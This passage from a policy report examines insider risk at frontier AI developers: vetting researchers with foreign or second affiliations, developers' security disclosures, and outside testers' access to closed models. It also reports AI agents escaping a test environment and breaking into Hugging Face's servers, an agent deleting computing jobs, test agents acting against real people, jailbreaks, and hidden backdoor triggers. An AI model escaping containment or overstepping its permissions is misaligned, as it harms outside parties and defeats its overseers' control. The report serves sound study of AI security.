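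The deeper review borrows a test from the rules on military technology. Under those rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from access, and in some circumstances an organisation can instead screen an employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and any other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on.

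This test comes much closer to identifying dual affiliation than a passport check does, because a paid post at a foreign university is a business or financial tie. The next table applies each kind of rule to four hypothetical researchers.

| Researcher | Rule on foreign persons | Screen for substantive contacts | Question about second posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen with a hidden contract at a Chinese university | Does not apply | May find travel or payments | Finds the contract only if the answer is honest or the employer checks it |
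| Canadian on a work visa with one job | Applies | Probably finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa with a disclosed post at an American university | Applies | May flag family and travel | Finds the post |
| Green-card holder who secretly advises an American rival | Does not apply | Probably finds nothing | Finds the role only if the answer is honest or the employer checks it |

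The screen is too broad, because "continuing contact" with a country's citizens could include a weekly phone call to one's parents. Many Chinese-born researchers would be flagged, as would an American professor with several Chinese doctoral students. A company that treated every such contact as a warning would in practice be back to judging people by where they come from. The screen is more useful if the reviewer looks for something a contact could exploit, such as a salary, a debt or a promise to deliver results.

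### The government's clearance guidelines

For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which US officials have used since 2017 to decide who may hold a security clearance. The 13 guidelines cover subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. The official weighs the person's whole record and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

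Khawam and Schnabel single out foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, but the guideline on outside activities is the most relevant to dual-affiliated researchers. It treats paid or unpaid work for a foreign organisation, and failure to report an outside activity when required, as possible concerns. The concern is reduced if the work does not conflict with the person's security duties, or if the person gives it up when told that it does. A developer could apply the guideline almost unchanged to a professor's second post, and could extend it to work for domestic competitors.

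Other parts of the directive would need rewriting. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so it is reasonable to test whether someone prefers another country to the United States. The test makes little sense for a French engineer who votes in French elections and has never claimed to be American. The rule on doubt is also harsh where hostile insiders are rare, because almost everyone it excludes will be innocent. That may be tolerable for the 20 or so people who can copy a model's weights, but much less so for a whole research department.

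### The promise of help with vetting

A private company cannot search intelligence files, so it may never learn what the government knows about an applicant. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the Anthropic letter, could narrow that gap. It gave defence, energy and intelligence agencies until early October to set up their partnerships with AI companies.

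The commitment is quite weak. Under the memorandum, the partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, alongside shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and protection for data centres, so an agency could meet the deadline without vetting any employees. The memorandum does not specify which employees the government would check or what it would tell their employer, and all of the work depends on funding from Congress.

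Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources, but a researcher could lose a job without learning why. The failed cases against Gang Chen and Anming Hu under the China Initiative show that federal investigators can be wrong about a scientist's foreign ties. A company that received only a recommendation would have trouble noticing such a mistake.

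### What employers may ask

Many frontier developers are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's background must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the applicant.

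Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Lyons has a point, since a real agent could learn from the report what the company had noticed. But a copy also lets an innocent applicant explain that the investigator confused two people with the same name. If Congress overrides the procedures, it could at least require someone independent of the company to hear the applicant's side.

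The federal Immigration and Nationality Act generally prohibits employers from discriminating by citizenship, immigration status or national origin when they hire or dismiss people. Someone on a temporary visa usually can't bring a claim of citizenship discrimination over hiring, but can still complain of discrimination by national origin. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Issues Guidance on Avoiding Immigration-Related Discrimination* (2023), the government's position is that employers cannot use export rules to justify reserving jobs for people of certain nationalities.

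The Justice Department found that until at least September 2021, General Motors required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as part of its export checks. Green-card holders were already US persons, so the company did not need to know their nationality. For almost two years, it had also combined the export check with the separate check that every American employer makes on a new worker's right to work. As a result, it demanded particular documents from foreign staff when the law let them choose which to show.

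The company settled in April 2023. It did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000, train its staff, separate the two checks and let the department monitor it, according to *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias* (van der Luit-Drummond, 2023). The penalty was trivial for a company of that size, but an AI developer could easily repeat the mistake, especially if it had to sort its whole staff by nationality overnight. Asking every employee with a given level of access the same questions about second posts and foreign contracts would be legally safer than questioning only the foreign ones.

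### Chinese scientists at the national laboratories

The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to AI. In a January 2026 letter, 11 Republican senators wrote that the department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting green-card holders, for access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2024 (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They asked the department to ban Chinese nationals from the laboratories entirely.

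According to a second letter, released by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) in June, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits in fiscal 2025 and held about 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, sometimes remotely. Some of these figures count people and others count visits, so adding them up would count some scientists more than once. The figures are also a poor measure of exposure to secrets. One of the letter's questions is whether any Chinese nationals can access export-controlled technology, and if so how many.

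In March 2025, Cotton and Lee introduced the GATE Act to restrict access to US national labs for citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Lee's office said in June 2026 that Democrats were blocking it in a Senate committee. A House version followed in August. Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reports that it would also end access for people already approved. The energy secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits outweighed the risks, and would have to inform Congress within 30 days. Han's *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears* reports that Paul Dabbar, a former senior energy official, had recommended a similar default ban with waivers at a Senate hearing.

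A waiver system can work as a ban or as a new form of vetting, depending on how many waivers the department grants. If it approved most applicants, officials would make much the same individual judgements as they do now, with more paperwork. The GATE Act would also not cover an American employee of a laboratory who has an undisclosed contract in China.

### The reported limits at NIST

In early 2026, managers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, told researchers that stricter rules would limit foreigners to three years there, including time already served. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that reviews were to begin in March with people from six "high-risk" countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and end with people from close allies such as Britain and Canada. NIST scientists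 understood that the limit would apply even to green-card holders, who count as US persons under export law.

A three-year limit is too short for most doctorates. Two partner universities, Colorado and Maryland, had 33 international students doing their research at NIST. Nobody had shown the scientists a written policy, though some saw the institute's computer system change the end dates of their agreements to earlier ones. One student expected that an experiment a foreign colleague had spent years building would sit idle for months. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) warned that the change would also make it harder for companies to work with NIST in fields that rely on foreign talent.

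On 6 March the acting director told staff by email that there was no ban on any country and no fixed time limit. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news site, found that the institute had not restored the agreements it had already shortened, and that some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. The head of one quantum technology company said the company would leave Colorado because of the changes. These are individual accounts, so it is unclear how many people left. They fit the larger studies of American pressure on ties with China, in which scientists changed their plans even though investigators had never accused them of anything.

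### The case for exclusion

The best argument for excluding Chinese nationals is that a foreign government may be able to force an honest person to help it. The senators cite China's National Intelligence Law, which they say obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand, even abroad. An employee with parents in China might have a spotless record until an official visits the parents, which no background check could predict.

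The senators add that China hides its researchers' official ties and that the Department of Energy has too few counterintelligence staff to check everyone. An employer can verify an employee's nationality in minutes, but a hidden contract may go undiscovered for years. Someone who thinks one stolen copy of a frontier model would be a disaster could accept much unfairness to honest people in return for a simple rule.

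However, the risk that a foreign government will coerce a researcher through their family depends on where the relatives live. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai is just as exposed as a Chinese colleague on a visa, but export law does not restrict the American's access. Extending the rule to everyone with family in China would match the risk more closely, but it would exclude many US citizens and probably break the law on national-origin discrimination.

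### The case against exclusion

As of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a CSET estimate that Khawam and Schnabel cite. Many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, so a rule on foreign persons would affect fewer than 70%. Even so, Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* observed that so many foreigners work on frontier models that a general version of the June order might make it illegal to develop them.

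Researchers who lose their access would also take what they know elsewhere, including the training methods they remember. China runs recruitment programmes for such people, so a ban meant to keep knowledge from China could send some of it there. The White House appears to want foreign specialists. Its August 2026 science strategy promised to attract and retain leading global talent in fields critical to national security, a change from a 2025 document that had described global talent as undercutting American workers, according to Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*.

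Excluding foreign persons also reduces the risk of theft less than limiting the number of people with access does, even on assumptions that favour exclusion. Suppose 1,000 people can reach the weights, 300 of them are foreign persons, and 1 in 1,000 US persons is hostile. Suppose also that the rate among foreign persons is three times as high, although no data establish such a difference.

| Policy | People with access | Expected hostile insiders |
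|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Exclude all foreign persons | 700 | 0.7 |
| Limit access to 50 people, with the same mix of nationalities | 50 | 0.08 |
| Limit access to 50 people, then exclude the foreign persons among them | 35 | 0.035 |

Excluding 300 foreign colleagues removes a little over half of the expected hostile insiders, while limiting access to 50 people removes 95% and lets everyone else continue research that does not require the weights. Adding the exclusion to that limit would roughly halve the remaining number, but it would shut out 15 people who may be among the best engineers in the company. The table also does not account for how a foreign sponsor might react. A sponsor that could no longer use visa holders could offer money to one of the 35 US persons instead.

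## What AI developers disclose about their own controls

Limiting who can copy a model's weights protects them only if the company enforces the limit, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of whether it does. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe some of their security measures, and more has come from journalists, court records and former staff. Companies choose what to publish and want to look secure, while former employees may know the weak points but may also be out of date or resentful.

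### The attackers each developer plans for

Five large developers have made public statements about whom they intend to keep out.

| Developer | The company's own statement | Court records and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protects weights from criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not from sophisticated insiders | Has recruited from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff |
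| OpenAI | Safeguards should withstand malicious people inside and outside the company | Staff complained for years about lax internal security |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability | Google missed Linwei Ding's uploads for 19 months |
| Meta | Would limit its most dangerous models to a small number of experts | Keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff |
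| xAI | Protects key model information from motivated attackers who do not work for a state | Alleges that an engineer copied files about Grok before leaving |

The statements from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their controls since. OpenAI's statement comes from its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 guide by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

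The statements cannot be used to rank the companies because they describe different things. xAI says it already has a certain level of protection, Google DeepMind recommends levels of protection for capabilities a model may reach, and OpenAI states a goal. Anthropic appears weakest on insiders partly because it has been the most explicit about what it cannot do.

### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

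Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls include a two-person rule for access to weights and an early form of the cap on outgoing data.

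Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 statement that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3". RAND's SL3, a different standard with a similar name, is meant to stop insiders. According to a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again excluded sophisticated insiders in its August risk report. It also excluded states that use previously unknown software flaws, and said no frontier developer could yet resist such attackers.

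In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic counted insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of their skill, if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. If Anthropic still uses this definition, the exclusion covers the people best placed to take a model, whether or not they have a second employer.

Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the industry than it commits to on its own. It thinks that once models can automate AI research, developers will probably need security close to RAND's SL4. It also recommends that developers ensure even a malicious employee with the highest access could do little to cause a catastrophe, which would mean restricting everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these standards alone because developers with weaker protections might then set the pace of AI development.

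Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human staff and AI systems. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the August report showed marginal progress towards this and related goals.

### Approvals, headcounts and second posts

The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including the two-person rule, the data cap, physical security keys, monitoring for unusual activity and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Most of these fit RAND's advice. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version does not identify which six, so readers cannot tell whether the two-person rule has exceptions.

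Anthropic's policy also omits the number of people who can access the weights, although this number strongly affects how many thieves to expect. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report the approximate number of employees and contractors at each access tier, the number who can use versions of a model with weaker safety filters, a summary of background checks for high-risk roles, and the number of people flagged as possible insider risks. They acknowledge that some of their advice, particularly on insiders, goes beyond current industry practice.

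They would send this information to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. That is a good reason to keep the details of monitoring secret, but a weaker one for hiding roughly how many people can copy a model. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from a range such as 20 to 50, while customers and researchers would learn whether the company had followed RAND's advice.

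California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. According to Delaney and colleagues, neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office.

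Developers' rules on staff who hold second posts are the hardest of their controls to see from outside. Anthropic's policy sets detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the outside experts who review its risk reports. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers and their managers also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. The policy has no matching rule for an Anthropic researcher who also works at a university.

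Companies usually put rules about outside work in employment contracts, like the one that barred Ding from outside work related to Google's business. The public tends to see these contracts only when a dispute reaches court. A developer could publish the questions it asks about outside roles, and the kinds of role that reduce a person's access, without helping a thief. Honest applicants with university posts could then find out before applying whether they would have to give up those posts.

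### Vetting, closed offices and contractors

In November 2026 the Financial Times described how large technology companies were trying to keep out foreign spies. Its report relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building in Menlo Park, California.

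These physical barriers would make it harder to plant a device like the recorder found at OpenAI. They don't protect against someone who works inside the closed area, so a company also has to decide which part-time researchers to let in.

The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, in which they watch the company's own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It did not explain what "strict" means, and the tests of screening methods give little reason to assume that stricter vetting finds more spies.

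Anthropic was more specific in the filing it made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares began trading in November. It wrote that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they joined. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about what could happen is weak evidence. The statement about fake applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has happened, although Constantin gives no number.

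Vetting can also miss people who work for a supplier. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people at companies that label data for Anthropic used its models through an internal route, and only their own employers had vetted them. In 2026, a few contractors at such companies exploited a software flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, ended the access within 90 minutes and found that nobody had taken weights.

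The arrangement resembles the one that let A. Q. Khan into the Almelo plant, where a subcontractor decided whom to trust with another organisation's secrets. The damage was much smaller in Anthropic's case because the company kept the weights and the contractors could only send the model questions, so a supplier's poor vetting did not lead to the loss of a model.

### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had worried about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign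 governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily.

OpenAI staff's most concrete complaint was about compartmentalization. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was so large and complicated that a thief might once have struggled to find anything useful, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Staff also worried about research documents on Slack and GitHub.

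OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store does not contain model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had taken charge of securing internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to the task in August.

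Both accounts could be true, since the employees were mainly describing code and research documents while OpenAI was defending its handling of weights. The sources are anonymous, and some of their complaints are about past practice. But several people made similar complaints over a long period, and reassigning a quarter of a team to fix the problem suggests it was real. A dual-affiliated researcher with ordinary access to the code could have learned a lot about OpenAI's methods without access to the weights.

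AsiaOne reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to hire Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the hidden recorder, for an AI company starting up in Saudi Arabia. The two often communicated. A rule that covers only second posts a person has accepted would miss an offer like this. A company could also ask staff with sensitive access to report serious attempts to recruit them, provided that reporting one does not count against them.

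### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A recent dispute at OpenAI over confidential information involved people who worked on safety. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's statement that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on sensitive information. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

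The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that how the company had talked about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Balesni wrote separately that he thought they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

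Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

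OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies, and called this a breach of trust. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company did not publicly identify the policies or the information. In Chan's account, neither side claimed that weights had left the company.

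An outsider cannot tell who is right. A researcher with permission to talk to an evaluator can still send it material the permission does not cover, and this can do harm even if the researcher means well. A company can also enforce a vague confidentiality rule more strictly against its critics than against everyone else. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need the text of the rule, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. An independent reviewer could examine all of this without publishing it.

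The case is a warning for anyone who designs controls on dual affiliation. Outside evaluators and the staff who work with them exchange sensitive information with another organisation as part of their jobs, so their activity can look much like a leak to a security team. A company can reduce the confusion by agreeing in writing who at the evaluator may receive which kinds of material, and by naming someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. The agreement makes it clear when an employee has broken a rule by sending something else, and gives employees who stay within it a defence.

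### Whistleblower protection and insider controls

A company's security also depends on employees who report problems. OpenAI's staff noticed the weaknesses in its code repository years before the public heard of them, and the biosecurity board that rejected a national screening programme wanted laboratories to rely largely on colleagues who speak up. If staff believe the company will treat a complaint as disloyalty, they may not warn it about thieves either.

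Whistleblower law offers only limited protection. SB 53 protects certain employees who assess or manage serious safety risks. They may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people within the company. Federal trade-secret law protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Neither law clearly protects a researcher who sends confidential material to a non-profit or a university colleague.

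These limits help separate whistleblowing from theft. A thief could claim to be acting in the public interest, but someone reporting a danger hardly ever needs to take the weights. A developer can therefore forbid all copying of the weights while leaving staff free to describe a problem to a regulator.

Staff can report possible breaches of Anthropic's policy internally and anonymously, with a choice of recipients. The company promises to investigate, to protect staff who report from retaliation and to update its board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

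Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work would make it hard to keep complaints anonymous. Records that could help identify a thief might also show who opened a document shortly before an anonymous complaint about it. A company could keep the reporting channel outside the monitored systems and forbid the insider-risk team to search for complainants. It could also require a second person, from outside that team, to approve any search that might identify a complainant, much as two people approve a copy of the weights.

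### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord, an agreement with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord has four layers: controls on the models, monitoring within the company, independent audits and oversight by the board of directors.

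The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though its supporters call it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

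The Accord's effect on insider risk will depend on what the auditors check. If a company only has to show that it has an insider-risk programme, every signatory could probably pass immediately. A more useful standard would require each company to show its auditor how many people can copy the weights, who approved each copy over the past year and whether those people had disclosed their other employers. The choice of auditor also matters, because a firm that wants to keep six very large clients has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for its outside reviewers would be a reasonable starting point.

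### Self-description without an audit

A company's account of its own controls is most believable when it is embarrassing. Anthropic gains little commercially by admitting that it cannot stop sophisticated insiders, so the admission is probably true. The same applies to its August account of an employee whose AI use it was not logging, which is better evidence about its logs than a general promise of strict monitoring. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started several others, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared, and it said that its monitoring still did not cover all employees.

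Published frameworks also let outsiders hold a company to its commitments. If Anthropic dropped the two-person rule, it would have to report the change or break its own policy. But a list of controls shows only that the company believes it has them, and it can be sincerely mistaken, as Anthropic was about its suppliers. For 11 months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on work done by Anthropic's data-labelling contractors, and the setting that switched them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic then had to correct a risk rating it had already published.

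Outside reviewers can reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to check part of the February risk report, which argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The review did not cover the security of the weights, and a similar check of that security could turn out better or worse for the company.

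Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and has significant redactions. The company regularly briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust on these reports, and the Trust can also request an outside review of all or part of one, but the results may stay private. About once a year, a separate review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures work. To find out whether a two-person rule works, an auditor could create a worthless file as large as a real model, store it under the same protections and ask an authorised engineer to copy it out with only one approval.

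## Ways for outside researchers to study closed models

Outside researchers need some access to a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps secret, to check the developer's claims about it. But everyone who receives special access becomes an insider. Researchers can send queries, read or change the model's internals through a controlled interface, run code in a remote secure environment, or work on the developer's premises. None of these methods requires giving researchers a copy of the weights, but they differ a lot in what researchers can learn and what could leak.

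### Researcher accounts and fellowships

The cheapest way to study a closed model is through an ordinary account. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give approved researchers free credit for queries, and OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000. With an account, a researcher can study a released model's accuracy, bias or refusals, but not its inner workings. If the developer retires the model, nobody else can repeat the experiment. The main risk is that someone uses the model's answers to train an imitation.

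A fellowship can give a researcher much more contact with a company's staff without giving them any more access to the weights. When Anthropic launched its fellowship programme in late 2024, it said fellows would work mainly with open models and public interfaces, and that its own researchers would mentor them. Such a fellow has roughly the same access to the models as a customer but hears far more about unpublished ideas. The company provides stipends and its researchers' time.

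Developers also offer special versions of their models to vetted cybersecurity specialists. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some of these specialists don't know exactly what access they have or how far they may probe the model. There is no shared standard for how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

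*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes clearer terms for three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes with the safety filters off. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers and the ability to fine-tune it on chosen data. White-box access adds full control over activations and over gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the result. A developer can provide even white-box access from its own servers.

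### The UK institute's tests of unreleased models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, tests leading models before release. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, though not all of them before release. It has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

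The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has access well beyond a customer's. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, internal documents on the safeguards and known weaknesses, and the scores that the safety filters gave each request. The testers and the company were in touch every day during critical phases.

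One jailbreak the testers found worked so broadly that Anthropic rebuilt the structure of its safeguards instead of patching the one flaw. CAISI also found two new weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online. By combining them with other techniques, its testers succeeded in about half of their trial attacks, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. These accounts come mostly from the companies and the testers, but companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

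Short access periods limit what outside testers can do. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model in the meantime, so the public receives a version the testers never saw.

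Outside testers can leak what they learn about defeating safeguards, and the tests they run on their own computers can affect people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

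The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The problem arose without a disloyal employee, so a developer that lends an unprotected model to outsiders should check the outsiders' systems as well as their staff.

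### The request to withhold models from British testers

In September 2026, AISI lost some of this access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations.

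Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report.

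The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two news reports. But Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. Anthropic declined to comment, but it probably withheld the model for the same reason, in which case the interruption lasted at least 32 days.

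AISI has since had special access to at least one new model. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. These tests do not show whether AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. The terms for future models are also uncertain. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published its framework for new models, so outsiders could not tell whether it restricted sharing with foreign governments.

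Testing after release can still find flaws, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes. No public evidence shows that the interruption to UK testing let a particular flaw through, and the official's stated reason did not involve a fear that British testers would leak anything. A developer that relies on one foreign government's testers could lose them at short notice, so it would be sensible to have other evaluators ready.

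### Why researchers want more than queries

Many researchers argue that querying a model reveals too little for a proper audit. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a particular three-word sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible sequences. A tester who tried a million a day would need more than 340,000 years to try them all. Real testers search more cleverly, but Charnock and colleagues say that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding such hidden triggers. A tester who can see activations may notice that the model processes some inputs unusually, though this isn't guaranteed.

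Internal numbers also make ordinary tests more precise. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who can only query the model needs thousands of queries to estimate that rate, while one who can read the probability of each word sees it immediately. Internal numbers matter even more for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, because answers alone do not show how the model produced them. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and Oxford, consider interpretability work almost impossible without gradients.

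Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving outside researchers access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind used an interface of this kind to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. One layer of a small model is far less than the full weights of a frontier model, and OpenAI changed its interface afterwards, but the result shows that an interface can leak some weights even if nobody can open the files. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers also need staff to set up and supervise the access.

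Charnock and colleagues accept these objections but think developers can largely address them with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, logs and confidentiality agreements. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. But it does not list activations, gradients or weights among the things it provided.

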